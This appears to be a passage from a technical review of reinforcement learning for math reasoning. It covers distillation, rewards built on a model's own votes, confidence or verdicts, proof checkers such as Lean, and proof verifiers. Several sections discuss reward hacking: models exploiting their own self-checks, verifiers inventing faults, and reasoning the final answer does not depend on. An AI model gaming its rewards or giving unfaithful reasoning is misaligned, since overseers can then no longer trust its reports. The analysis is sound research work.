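To study distillation, Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions. DeepSeek had trained one on about 800,000 responses, reportedly from DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues trained the other on solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger Qwen model, using only MATH problems that the small model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They expected these solutions to teach a better style of reasoning without adding knowledge.

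Both versions became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's clearly solved more problems. With 256 attempts on AIME 2025, it solved 70.0%, against 56.7% for the original model, which did no better with 512. The version trained on familiar problems beat the original with few attempts, but its lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Its accuracy also dropped to zero on seven of the 18 hard test problems mentioned above, more than chance would likely produce, compared with two for DeepSeek's version.

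Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. That is plausible, but the two versions also had different teachers and very different amounts of data, since the second learned from at most 30,000 solutions. Nobody measured the knowledge in either set. A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so the teacher's solution to a problem the model can already solve may still contain a method that is new to it. A cleaner test would use one teacher and equal numbers of solutions, and vary only whether the small model could already solve the problems.

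New knowledge isn't enough, either. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to copy the full human solutions to the hard problems, its AIME 2025 score with 16 attempts fell from 77.3% to 64.1%. The solutions must have contained steps the model rarely found, but their style differed from the model's own reasoning, and copying them seems to have disrupted that reasoning.

### Whether the reward or the text did the work

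The solvable set can grow in the same way whether the ability came from the reward or from the added text. To find out which was responsible, a researcher needs one run with the reward alone, one with the text alone and one with both. Two of these studies allow that comparison.

| Test | Before training | Reward alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, 16 attempts (Qu and colleagues) | 7.4% | 32.9% | 12.4% | 42.5% |
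| AIME 2025, 1 attempt (Qu and colleagues) | 48.1% | 49.6% | 33.9% | 53.1% |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt (Yan and colleagues) | 11.5% | 25.1% | 22.2% | 29.4% |
| AIME 2025, 1 attempt (Yan and colleagues) | 4.9% | 15.3% | 22.3% | 23.1% |

"Text alone" means copying complete solutions. In the first two rows, "both" means practice with partial solutions as hints. Qu and colleagues also had the model copy the hints followed by its own successful continuations. This raised its score on the hard problems to 24.5%, still below its score with the reward alone.

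In the last row, copying accounts for nearly the whole gain. The teacher's solutions probably supplied most of what the model lacked, and the reward added little. In the first row, the reward produced most of the gain, and the text helped only when the model had to build on it. Differences in the texts and the models may explain this. Yan and colleagues used tens of thousands of long solutions from a reasoning model to train a student that rarely solved AIME problems. Qu and colleagues used human-written solutions to 256 problems, and their model already solved nearly half of AIME 2025 in one attempt.

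Even when the text supplied the missing step, the reward can still matter. A model may produce the step only occasionally after reading or copying it, and rewarded practice can then make it reliable. The curriculum of Cai and colleagues follows this plan, but without a run trained only on the worked solutions, we can't tell how much the reward contributed.

Distillation also doesn't explain how the teacher acquired the ability. DeepSeek-R1 learned partly from rewards for correct answers, so its solutions are outside information for a small model but may contain something that reinforcement learning first produced in the large one. If no person or model has solved a problem, there is no solution to copy or split into hints.

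## Rewards taken from the model's own judgement

RLVR needs an answer key, though not worked solutions. Researchers have tried to remove this need by computing the reward from the model's own outputs. If this worked, developers could train on any problem they could write down. The risk is that a model that gets a problem wrong will also misjudge its answer.

### Three rewards that need no answer key

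*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) rewards confidence with a method called RLSC, which aims to raise the probability that two attempts at the same problem are identical. This probability equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible texts. Training samples 16 attempts per question and makes each one more likely, weighted by the attempt's own probability plus a constant such as 0.1.

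After 10 or 20 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, or from four of the 30 problems to eight. The model had trained on those same problems, without their answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 20.7% for the model before this training, which would cut the gain by more than half. Li, Skripkin and colleagues note that the original model often did not work properly in their tests, so part of the improvement may come from better-formed answers.

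Confidence probably had little to do with the gain. A long solution's total probability is tiny compared with a constant of 0.1, so the update reinforces all 16 attempts almost equally. Reinforcing everything a model writes equally has no average effect, for the same reason that a baseline has none. Random rewards can also raise this model's scores, but the study reports no run with them.

A second kind of reward uses agreement between attempts. In Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), as Li, Skripkin and colleagues describe it, the training program draws 64 attempts at a question and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The literature calls this majority voting, although the most common answer may come from far fewer than half the attempts.

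*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 to 68.1%, again after training on the test problems. It lists the untrained model's accuracy as 33.2% for a vote between two attempts, which can't be more accurate than a single attempt. That is far above the 13.3% and 20.7% in the other two studies, so the figures may come from an easier test mislabelled as AIME 2024.

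The third kind of reward is the model's verdict on its own answer. The program prompts the model to judge whether its own solution to a problem is correct, and gives a reward of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The AIME results described below for this reward come from training that also used true answers.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 30 twice and the right answer, 244, once. If attempts are rewarded for matching the true answer, GRPO gives the correct attempt an advantage of +2.65. If they are instead rewarded for matching the majority answer, each of the five attempts that gave 12 gets an advantage of +0.77 and the correct attempt gets −1.29. Training on the majority vote therefore makes the rare success less likely, although ordinary training would have strengthened it most.

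### How a vote strengthens a wrong answer

He and colleagues worked out where this leads with the formula given earlier for the best possible result under a penalty, which multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With a majority vote, r is 1 for every text that ends in the most common answer and 0 for the rest. If p is the probability of the most common answer, perfect training changes it to

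p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), whether the answer is right or wrong. If training then restarts from the new model and repeats the vote, it multiplies the odds by the same factor again. The table shows this for a problem where the most common answer is wrong and β is 1.

| Full steps | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer |
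|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00004 |

A reward for the true answer would have raised the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.59 in the first step. After ten steps of voting, the model would have only about a 1% chance of finding the right answer in 256 attempts, so a problem that was easy at first, like problem A, would no longer be in the solvable set.

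An actual update moves only part of the way towards p′. To see how far repeated updates go, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The most common answer made up 7% to 15% of the attempts at the start and at least 98.5% after 50 updates on all four problems. The same answer remained the most common throughout training on each problem.

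They prove that, if the winner stays the same and every update makes progress, its share approaches 1. The surviving texts keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, so this is pure sharpening. They sketch a similar argument for most confidence rewards. A text that is already likely gets a higher reward. Training then makes it more likely, which maintains or increases its lead in reward.

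Majority voting therefore can't help the model solve a problem like B, where the right answer turns up three times in a thousand, unless something else first makes that answer the most common one. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most common answer was right on only about a fifth of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, so a vote would reward a wrong answer on the rest.

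### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition, and averaged the scores over 32 attempts per problem. Early in training, the voting reward did at least as well as the true-answer reward on all three tests. Later, the voting reward kept rising while the test scores fell, and it matched the true answers less and less.

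The theorem explains the early gains better than the collapse. If the most common answer to each problem stayed the same, the model would learn to give that answer in a single attempt. A vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so accuracy would rise and then level off. Instead, it fell, and in some runs the reward was incorrect for nearly every attempt. That can happen only if the model almost always gives the same wrong answer to a problem, including problems where the vote was originally right.

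The missing element is probably that all the problems share the same parameters. A model can earn the voting reward by reasoning to the same answer each time, or through any habit that makes its answers less varied. Such a habit spreads to other problems, where it can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. In another experiment, He and colleagues took a single vote on each of 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates with those votes fixed. The model's answers to each training problem became unanimous, and its scores on all three competitions dropped to zero. The votes could not have got worse, so the harm must have had another source. But reusing old attempts for so many updates may damage a model under any reward, and He and colleagues describe no matching run with true answers.

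Changes to the training mostly hastened or delayed the collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per vote and within 220 steps with 16, but with eight or fewer it was still stable after one pass through the data. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards agreement. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

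The confidence rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole text, the solutions became very short, as they did when Mittal and colleagues trained a model to write likely texts. When the reward was low entropy averaged over the tokens, the model padded its solutions with repeated text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Self-certainty, which measures how far each token's distribution is from uniform, did not collapse within one pass, but it improved the model less.

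### Training on a few problems

He and colleagues tested a self-assessment reward on single problems by training the same model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with 100 passes per problem. The reward was the trajectory-level entropy reward, the average log-probability of an attempt's tokens. They compared the answers the model gave before and after training when it always picked the most likely next token. On 22 problems, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

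The two corrections are consistent with the sharpening view. On both problems, the most confident of the eight attempts was usually right even though the token-by-token answer was wrong. The model already gave the right solution a high probability relative to other complete texts, and training made it produce that solution.

Sharpening on one problem can also help with another. He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems where the most confident attempt was mostly wrong, and tested it on two others. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly, so they were the most favourable test cases available. The result therefore doesn't show how often sharpening on one problem helps with another.

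A larger version used 32 problems whose most common answer in 64 attempts was wrong. After 100 steps, the votes were always wrong, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. The gain on AIME was at most about two points for a model that scored around 5%. Still, a reward that is wrong on every training problem can't have taught the model which answers are right, so something more general must have improved, perhaps how consistently it finishes a solution.

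The number of problems mattered more than the accuracy of the votes. Over 600 updates of 32 problems each, training remained stable on a fixed set of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same with three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems drifted only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

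A simpler explanation is that GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero once all eight attempts at a problem agree. With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times and its attempts soon agreed on all of them, so training effectively stopped. With 16,384 problems, it saw each about once, so there were always new problems where training could reduce disagreement among its attempts.

A short training run on a small set of problems seems fairly safe. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its scores improved on that test and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. A developer with a fixed list of questions and no answers could use this method to answer more of them correctly, provided the model's most common answers are already good enough.

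### The collapse as a forecast

He et al. also propose using the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. They define the collapse step as the point where the voting reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1% of attempts, and argue that a model that collapses later will gain more. They compared seven base models on AIME 2024, and included the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 as an alternative predictor.

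| Base model | Collapse step | Gain from training on true answers | pass@256 minus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Apart from one tie, the collapse step ranks the models in exactly the order of their gains, which is a good result for a test that takes little compute. The rival predictor also gets the order roughly right. But seven models from three families is a small sample, and much of the pattern comes from the Qwen models, which collapse later and gain more than the others. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If later collapse predicted larger gains in general, the larger model should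 gain less from rewards based on true answers, which would be surprising.

He et al. say an advantage of the test is that it needs no answer key. But they define the collapse step by agreement with the true reward, which can't be calculated without an answer key. A developer might watch for unanimity instead, but the table does not show whether that would work.

If the forecast is sound, it supports the view that RLVR depends heavily on what the base model can already do. A model lasts longer under voting rewards when its most common answers are often right, and such a model also earns more reward when its answers are checked against the true ones. The gains in the table are one-attempt averages, so they could all come from shifting probability toward answers the model could already produce.

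### When checking is easier than solving

One advantage of a verdict over a vote is that it can favour an answer that few attempts reach. Finding three numbers that satisfy a set of equations may take a page of algebra, while checking them takes a line. Researchers call this difference the gap between generating and verifying. Not every problem has this gap. For example, to check that a number has 26,244 divisors of a certain kind, a model more or less has to count them again.

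Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and, when judging its own solutions, accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A third of the accepted attempts are then right, up from 10% of all attempts, although a vote among the attempts might well have rejected the right answer. In general, keeping only accepted attempts multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 4.5 here.

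Whether training on such a verdict goes wrong later depends on which wrong solutions the model accepts. If it accepts each wrong solution 20% of the time at random, wrong solutions get an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.9, so training keeps favouring right solutions. The verdict is just as accurate at the start if a fifth of the wrong solutions share one convincing fallacy that the model always accepts, and it always rejects the rest. But solutions with the fallacy then get a reward of 1, while right solutions still average 0.9. With β at 1 and repeated full steps, the share of right solutions rises from 10% to 26% by the fourth step, falls to 17% by the tenth and reaches 3% by the thirtieth. A developer who looked only at the early steps would conclude that training was working.

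*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a model judges its own solutions, taking the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the right ones and its accuracy on the wrong ones. A coin toss would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9% before reinforcement learning and 49.2% after ordinary GRPO. Verdicts with a score near 50% could still be informative. A model that accepted 95% of its right solutions and rejected a third of its wrong ones would also score about 49%, but it would accept right solutions only 1.4 times as often as wrong ones, which is a weak signal to train on.

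He and colleagues got better results from verdicts on Countdown, where arithmetic is enough to check an answer, so that experiment belongs with proof checkers and other outside tests.

### Self-assessment trained against true answers

LaSeR improves the verdict by training it. In ordinary use, once a model has finished a solution, nobody looks at what it would write next. Yang and colleagues choose a token that the model never uses and read off its probability at that point. The model's score for its own solution is

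score = 0.1 × (log-probability of the token + 23)

The number 23 cancels the token's usual log-probability, which is about −23 after any solution. Training adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between this score and the true reward. The score should be 1 for a right solution, so the log-probability should rise to −13, while after a wrong solution it should stay at −23. Even at −13, the token's probability is only about two in a million, so the model almost never writes it and the extra training hardly disturbs its reasoning.

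After a warm-up period, the score also counts toward the reward. Each attempt's advantage is then 0.9 times the ordinary advantage plus 0.1 times an advantage computed from the scores.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5% | 1.6% | 14.8% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 16.2% | 13.8% | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| LaSeR | 15.4% | 15.7% | 42.7% | 79.6% |

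The model's verdicts improved greatly, to about the level of a separate 72-billion-parameter model trained to judge solutions, but its answers hardly improved. LaSeR did slightly worse than GRPO on one AIME and slightly better on the other, and its average gain was only 0.9 points. Most of the benefit comes after training, when the model can use its own scores to weight its votes on problems that have no answer key.

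LaSeR fits every score to a true answer, so training still requires the answer key that a self-assessment reward was meant to replace. The scores can be accurate on new problems only as far as those problems resemble the old ones. For general questions outside mathematics, Yang and colleagues used another model to check the answers, and the verdicts reached only 65% to 70% accuracy during training. Adding the scores to the reward then made the model worse, so they left the scores out.

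The score could add something that the key can't in only one case, when all eight attempts fail. The ordinary advantages are then zero, but the scores can still differ, so the update favours the failed attempt that the model rates highest. This works as a shaped reward if a high rating means that the attempt was nearly right, but it strengthens the mistake if a high rating means that the mistake was hard to spot. The published averages don't separate the groups where every attempt failed from the rest.

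Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, use the answer key in another way. The model writes its own criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents, and a separate fixed model checks which attempts meet them. A criterion counts only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with reaching the right answer across several attempts at the same question. Sheng and colleagues say that such criteria provide reliable guidance even without a reward for the final answer, but selecting the criteria still requires the true answers. On a problem the model always fails, the correlation can't be calculated, so no criterion can be used.

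The forced-answer method of Gai and colleagues also depends on the answer key, as does *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. *CALIBER* compares the first statement with the share of attempts that succeed on that problem, and the second with whether that particular attempt was correct.

### Whether a trained model's confidence is reliable

A developer might hope that RLVR on true answers would make a model's judgement good enough to guide its further training. To test how different kinds of training change confidence, Li, Du and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned to copy a stronger model's correct solutions, one trained with GRPO on true answers, and one trained with on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model guides the student token by token on the student's own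 attempts. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favours a few next tokens over the others.

They first measured confidence before any reasoning and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a problem the model solves gets a higher confidence than one it fails. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over four tests, AUROC averaged 0.594 for the original model, 0.644 after on-policy distillation and 0.320 after GRPO. The GRPO model was therefore more confident on the problems it went on to fail.

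At this point the measure depends only on the first token of the solution, and a model's confidence in that token need not reflect how hard it finds the problem. The score of 0.320 is still informative, because treating high confidence as a sign of difficulty changes it to 0.680, the best of all the versions. But a developer would need true answers to discover that the scale was reversed.

Confidence averaged over a finished solution was much more useful. The table compares a plain vote with a vote among the most confident tenth of attempts, with results averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

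| Version | Plain vote | Vote among the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Copied solutions | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only the GRPO model clearly benefited. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, a gain of about three problems. Even so, taking its most confident attempt was slightly worse than a plain vote, at 56.9%. The evidence covers only mathematics and versions of one 7-billion-parameter model.

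Other work seems to point the opposite way. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that supervised training on examples gives well-calibrated confidence, while PPO and GRPO make models overconfident. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) find severe overconfidence after on-policy distillation, which they attribute to a teacher that sees information the student won't have when deployed.

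These findings can all be true, because overconfidence and poor ranking are different faults. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but it still ranks them correctly. The overconfidence is a problem for a user deciding whether to believe an answer, but it hardly matters for GRPO, because the advantages depend only on how attempts at the same problem compare with one another. Judged by ranking, a GRPO-trained model's confidence in its finished solutions is a better candidate for a reward than its overconfidence suggests.

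However, Li, Du and colleagues measured confidence before any training had rewarded it. A signal that ranks a fixed model's attempts well can stop doing so once the model is trained to increase it. Entropy failed in a similar way in He and colleagues' experiments, where repeated text made it a useless guide. To notice such a failure in time, a developer would have to keep checking the rewards against true answers on at least some problems.

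## Checks that do not depend on the model

A self-assessment reward fails when the same flaw leads the model both to make a mistake and to approve it. For example, one of Deng's AIME solutions contains a false rule about cubes and remainders. A model that relies on this rule will probably accept it again when checking its work. A program that tests the rule on every number from 0 to 26 will show that it is false, regardless of the model's judgment.

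A check is independent if its errors do not follow from those of the model being trained. An independent check can still be inaccurate. For example, tests that cover only easy cases do not depend on the model, but they still pass bad programs. A check can also become less independent over time, because training steers the model towards whatever wrong attempts the check passes. In their survey of training without human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

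### Five common checks

The table ranks the common checks from strictest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the axioms and definitions | A formal statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Running a program | The output is right for the inputs tried | Failures on other inputs |
| Answer key | The final answer matches | Bad reasoning, lucky guesses and mistakes in the key |
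| A different model | Another model found no fault | Fallacies that both models learned from similar texts |
| The same model with another prompt | The model found no fault in its own work | Any mistake that it would make again |

The ranking has exceptions. An answer key ranks below a proof checker because it covers only the final answer, but it is just as independent of the model because its answers predate training. Running a program can settle a question if there is only one case to test, as with the value of an arithmetic expression. A different model is more independent the more its training data and methods differ from those of the model it judges.

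### How strict a check has to be

Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at a problem is correct, and that a check passes every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the check passes 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the rewarded attempts are correct.

If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, the share of rewarded attempts that are correct is p / (p + f(1 − p)). The table gives this share for example problems A, B and C and for the case above.

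| Chance of a correct attempt | 1% of wrong attempts pass | 0.1% pass | 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (problem A) | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 0.003 (problem B) | 23% | 75% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.0000001 (problem C) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Most rewarded attempts are correct only if wrong attempts pass the check less often than the model produces correct ones. A check that works almost perfectly on problem A is useless on problem C. New abilities would show up on the hardest problems, so those need the strictest checks. An AIME answer key passes about 0.1% of uniform guesses, which puts it in the middle column.

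Random errors do less damage than a shared fallacy, as is also true when a model judges its own work. If the wrong attempts that pass in the first example all contain the same fallacy, they get the same reward as correct solutions and are ten times as common. Ideal training would make both more likely and preserve that ratio, so the model would end up passing the check every time while being wrong 91% of the time. Correct solutions would also become about 90 times more common, so the training might make the problem easier to solve, but nobody could tell that from the score.

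A second check helps only if it rejects some of the wrong attempts that the first one passes. If two checks each pass 1% of wrong attempts and their errors are unrelated, only one wrong attempt in 10,000 passes both, and 91% of the rewarded attempts are correct. If both checks pass the same wrong attempts, that share stays at 9%, as with one check.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

Self-checking should work best where checking is easiest. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and evaluating them on 1,000 others. In one version, the model wrote an expression and then judged, under a second prompt, whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. Another version used the trajectory-level entropy reward, which favours confident attempts. The third used the true score, computed by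 a program.

The model's own verdicts trained the self-checking version, and the program only measured how often those verdicts were right. The main text doesn't make clear which of the two supplied the training reward, but an appendix describes the self-verification reward as the "proxy reward used during training".

Both models became more accurate with self-checking than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, the self-checking model's verdicts matched the true score less often, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own check. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the true score rose throughout. They conclude that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles.

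The rising true score supports that conclusion, but the recovery in agreement is weak evidence. A check that accepted everything would agree with the true score as often as the model was right, so agreement would rise as the model improved even if the verdicts had become worthless. The runs also lasted only about 600 updates, whereas the most stable voting rewards took roughly 1,000 to collapse. The discussion focuses on the advantage over entropy and omits how close self-checking came to training on the true score.

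He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. By the definition used here, however, it is the least independent check in the table, and its quality depended on the model. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, which instructed it to reject missing expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. An instruction-tuned version of the same model learned with either prompt, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. The experiment shows that a dependent check can be good enough when each verdict takes only a line of arithmetic, though few AIME solutions are that easy to check.

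### Learning from a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes the next tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. A search program follows the most promising options, and Lean carries out or rejects each tactic. Each tactic reduces the reward by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

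AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps of human proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model based on Google's Gemini translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove some of these statements and disprove others, and Lean checked the results. Many of the translations presumably differed from the originals, but this did little harm, because a bad translation changed which statement AlphaProof practised on without making a false proof pass. An unreliable model can therefore supply the problems as long as the check on the attempts is reliable.

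When AlphaProof still can't solve a problem, a generator writes many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof trains on these variants, learning from the ones it can solve, and then retries the original. Lean again checks the proofs.

The table shows the share of problems solved. The first two rows give results for search alone. Formal-imo contains past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the Putnam is a competition for North American undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

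| Average computation per problem | Formal-imo | Putnam test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second, so it is hard to tell how much of the later gain came from learning. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on formal-imo and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. At the same rate per tenfold increase, further search would have added about 12 and 13 points. Training on variants added 14.6 and 16.7. If search alone would have levelled off, as it often does, more of the gain came from training.

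AlphaProof's main training run provides better evidence of new abilities. The final version solved about 30% of the historical IMO problems with only 300 search steps, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. In Yue and colleagues' comparisons, however, the untrained model caught up when it had enough attempts. Lucky answers can't explain the final version's lead, because Lean accepts only complete proofs. But the earlier versions also guided their searches less well, so giving them more search isn't quite the same as drawing more independent attempts. AlphaProof had also seen few formal proofs before reinforcement learning, so it had an unusual amount left to learn.

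At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. It failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. The main training had already used about 80,000 TPU-days.

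People translated the IMO problems into Lean by hand, because a proof checker can't detect a mistranslation. Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved nearly all the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

### A proof verifier that has to keep up

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the verifier, to check such proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a mostly sound one with small errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to write a critique and a score, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference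 between its score and the mathematicians'.

Under this reward, the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate some of the critiques and trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

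Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's score as the reward for a proof generator. When asked to judge its own proofs, the generator tended to call them correct even where the verifier easily found flaws, so they also rewarded accurate self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward. The other 0.24 depends on how closely the generator's own score matches the verifier's and on whether its critique is sound. A worthless proof can therefore receive 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless, but it receives nothing if the generator rates it as perfect.

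A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier must improve too. To label difficult new proofs without experts, the program collects many critiques of each proof and has the meta-verifier check every critique that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

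Repeating the critique helps catch flaws that the verifier often misses, but not flaws it never detects. If one critique finds a certain flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. But if each critique also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw, at least one of the 64 will do so for 96% of perfect proofs, which is why the meta-verifier is necessary.

That limitation matters because the generator and verifier are not very independent. In each round, the generator starts from the verifier's parameters, and later verifiers start from a model that combines both skills. The first round relied on mathematicians' scores. Shao and colleagues say the later automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but they give no figure.

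Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, generated 64 critiques of each new proof, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. When it failed, it could usually identify real faults in its own proof. So the verifier was still reliable at this level, at least on the 24 problems from three competitions. The study didn't give the starting model the same number of attempts, so it can't show which proofs were beyond the model before training.

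### Right answers without the reasoning

Checking a model's answers against a key can't show whether its written reasoning is sound or whether the model used it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer depends on the written reasoning and how clearly the reasoning points to that answer.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and compare the model's probability of giving its final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. They average these differences, so the result is zero if the reasoning never changes how likely the answer is. To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer twice, with and without the question. An attempt counts as sufficient if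 the two answers agree.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. During training, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On puzzles where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well or better.

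The comparison with direct answers is the most telling result because it shows that the model could learn those tasks without written reasoning. That reasoning could still have been correct, even if it was unnecessary, and the sufficiency measure may penalise sound reasoning that refers to "the second row" without copying it out. Results were better on tasks that need explicit calculation. For example, causal importance rose on Countdown and an advanced geometry task. AIME problems are probably more like these tasks than like puzzles that a small model can solve directly.

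Changing the reward can fix the problem. When Yu and colleagues added the two measures to the reward, both measures improved and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. A small amount of training on good worked solutions beforehand also helped. But GPT-4o-mini scores sufficiency, so a model rewarded for sufficiency learns to produce reasoning that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This makes the added check less independent than RLVR's check of the final answer.

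### Where the attempts and the problems come from

Even a perfect check can only select among the model's attempts. On problem C, Lean would reject almost every attempt, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. A looser check would produce more rewards, but almost all of them would go to wrong attempts. AlphaProof avoids this dilemma by keeping the check strict and changing the problems.

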